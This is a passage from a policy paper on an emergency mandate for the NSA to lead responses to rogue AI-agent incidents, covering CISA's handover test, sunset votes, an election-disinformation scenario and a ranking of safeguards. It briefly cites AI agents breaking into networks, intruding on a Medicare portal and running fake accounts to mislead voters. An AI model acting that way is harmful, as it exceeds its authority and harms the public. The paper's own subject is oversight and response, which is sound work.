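- CISA deletes personal data 30 days after the case closes, unless a court orders it to keep a particular record.
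- CISA can keep the agent's code, its addresses and a description of its methods.
- An inspector from outside both agencies checks the search logs every month.

Keeping data at CISA makes the handover easier because there is no archive to move. It also means that a breach of CISA's computers would expose all the data, so the inspector should check the computers' security first.

The handover test takes place in month nine, in an unannounced exercise that starts at three on a Sunday morning. Congress's auditor, the GAO, marks it with help from an outside laboratory. CISA has to deal with two agents in different networks at once for 72 hours. With four analysts on each shift and three shifts a day, that requires 24 people, and reservists count. The exercise covers the five measures of civil capacity:

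| Measure | What CISA has to do |
|---|---|
| Legal power | Get an order against an uncooperative company from a real judge hearing a mock case |
| Technical staff | Work out an unfamiliar agent's next target from its logs within six hours |
| Secure facilities | Read a classified report and turn it into a warning that a hospital can use within two hours |
| Round-the-clock work | Answer the first call within 15 minutes and keep both teams staffed |
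| Access to companies | Reach someone able to stop the agent at each leading AI company within an hour |

From month six, CISA leads all but the most serious cases while the NSA observes, so the exercise isn't its first time leading a response. CISA may still fail the legal test because current law lets it ask a judge for so little. In that case the NSA couldn't do any better, and the failure would be a reason for Congress to change the law rather than extend the NSA's role. CISA can retake any part of the exercise in month eleven.

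### When CISA isn't ready at month twelve

In a hypothetical case, CISA would pass every test except the technical one. It would have 15 analysts who can read an agent's logs instead of 24, and the GAO would report that Congress had funded the other nine positions but hiring took too long.

A plain sunset clause would leave a gap in January, and a rule that kept the NSA in place until CISA passed would last indefinitely. The stretched version of Ackerman's rule falls between the two. It requires 261 members of the House and 60 senators to agree before the NSA can keep its power to take the lead for six more months. That is demanding but possible, since a short extension of section 702 got exactly 261 House votes in April 2026. The renewal should cover only the parts CISA failed. CISA could still run its operations centre, send warnings and deal with the companies, while the NSA supplied nine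 analysts.

If the vote to renew the mandate fails, the NSA would lose the lead but could still lend analysts to CISA under Executive Order 12333. CISA would have too few people of its own to direct them, and some responses would be slower. Letting the mandate expire is still a realistic choice because this loss is much smaller than having no agency to call on.

A government that wanted the NSA to stay could also deliberately underfund CISA. The GAO should therefore report not only whether CISA failed but why. Congress could require that any money for extending the NSA's role be matched by an equal amount for hiring at CISA. This wouldn't stop a determined majority, but by month 24 a renewal would need 80% of both houses, so supporters of the NSA would do better to propose a permanent role openly and defend it in hearings.

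### When the NSA asks to cover election disinformation

In September 2027, two months before state elections, the NSA reports that AI agents are running thousands of social media accounts and telling voters the wrong election date. It asks to extend its mandate to these agents. The request has some merit because the NSA's existing analysts could trace the agents, a foreign state may be behind them, and the harm will happen within weeks.

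The duty director should refuse, because disinformation isn't on the list of incident types and she has no power to add it. The mandate's definition requires an agent to get past a technical barrier, so that the NSA can't call access unauthorised just because agents broke social media companies' rules by opening fake accounts. If an agent has broken into a county's election computers, the existing mandate covers it, and the NSA can help with the break-in without judging what anyone has written about the election.

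Congress could add disinformation to the NSA's mandate through a new law, but it would have to decide whether the reasons for the original mandate still apply, and they mostly don't. Local election officials can publish the right date, and social media companies can remove accounts spreading disinformation. If the NSA knows from secret sources who runs those accounts, it can tell the FBI. The NSA can also recognise an intrusion fairly easily without taking a political view. It often can't do the same when deciding which statements about an election are false, and it answers to a president whose party has candidates in that election.

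A civil responder could make the same request. CISA worked with social media companies on false claims about the 2020 election, and in 2023 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused it of straying from cyber security into policing speech. In early 2025 the Trump administration placed on leave staff who had done this work. Even someone who rejects this criticism of CISA could conclude that an emergency mandate should not cover election speech, whichever agency holds it.

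### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

No government has tried these safeguards together for AI incidents. Some have been tried in other fields, and the ranking below is approximate because it is based on a few well-known cases.

| Rank | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Money and expert staff for a named successor | Atomic energy and Germany's codemakers; NIST did worse without the experts |
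| 2 | A civil body present from the first day | Operation Warp Speed ended on time; civil bodies led Australia's Medicare response |
| 3 | Public rules, unclassified summaries and reports to legislatures | Public bills let outsiders object in 1946 and 1987; surveillance law changed after leaks, not official summaries |
| 4 | Help without powers to punish | NASA's aviation reports and Britain's NCSC |
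| 5 | Public review after incidents | Long use in aviation; the US cyber board lasted three years |
| 6 | Cleared inspectors and courts | They exposed improper FBI searches, but presidents can dismiss inspectors |
| 7 | Sunset clauses | They force votes and some reforms, but Congress usually renews |
| 8 | Data limits and deletion dates | Common in law, with serious breaches |
| 9 | Separation from offensive work | Germany did it, but nobody has measured the effect on incident response |
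| 10 | Approval by a civil official | Australian law requires it, but its use in an AI incident is untested |

Seconding staff is among the better-supported safeguards because of the German case, in which people moved permanently. The American exchanges of 2010 are much weaker evidence for it. Written triggers, lists of incident types, rising majorities and a handover test based on an exercise rest almost entirely on argument. South Africa's 60% rule is a precedent for one step of Ackerman's design, but it is better evidence of how such a rule can be avoided than of how it works.

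The trigger is at least easy to test on past cases. None of the four cases from 2026 meets the conditions for putting the NSA in the lead, based on the public evidence. Under the hypothetical mandate, CISA could perhaps have asked the NSA for help with the intrusion at Hugging Face, if it had judged serious harm to other networks likely. The agent in the Medicare portal had finished weeks before anyone at OpenAI recorded the breach, and the visa applications didn't involve getting past any barrier.
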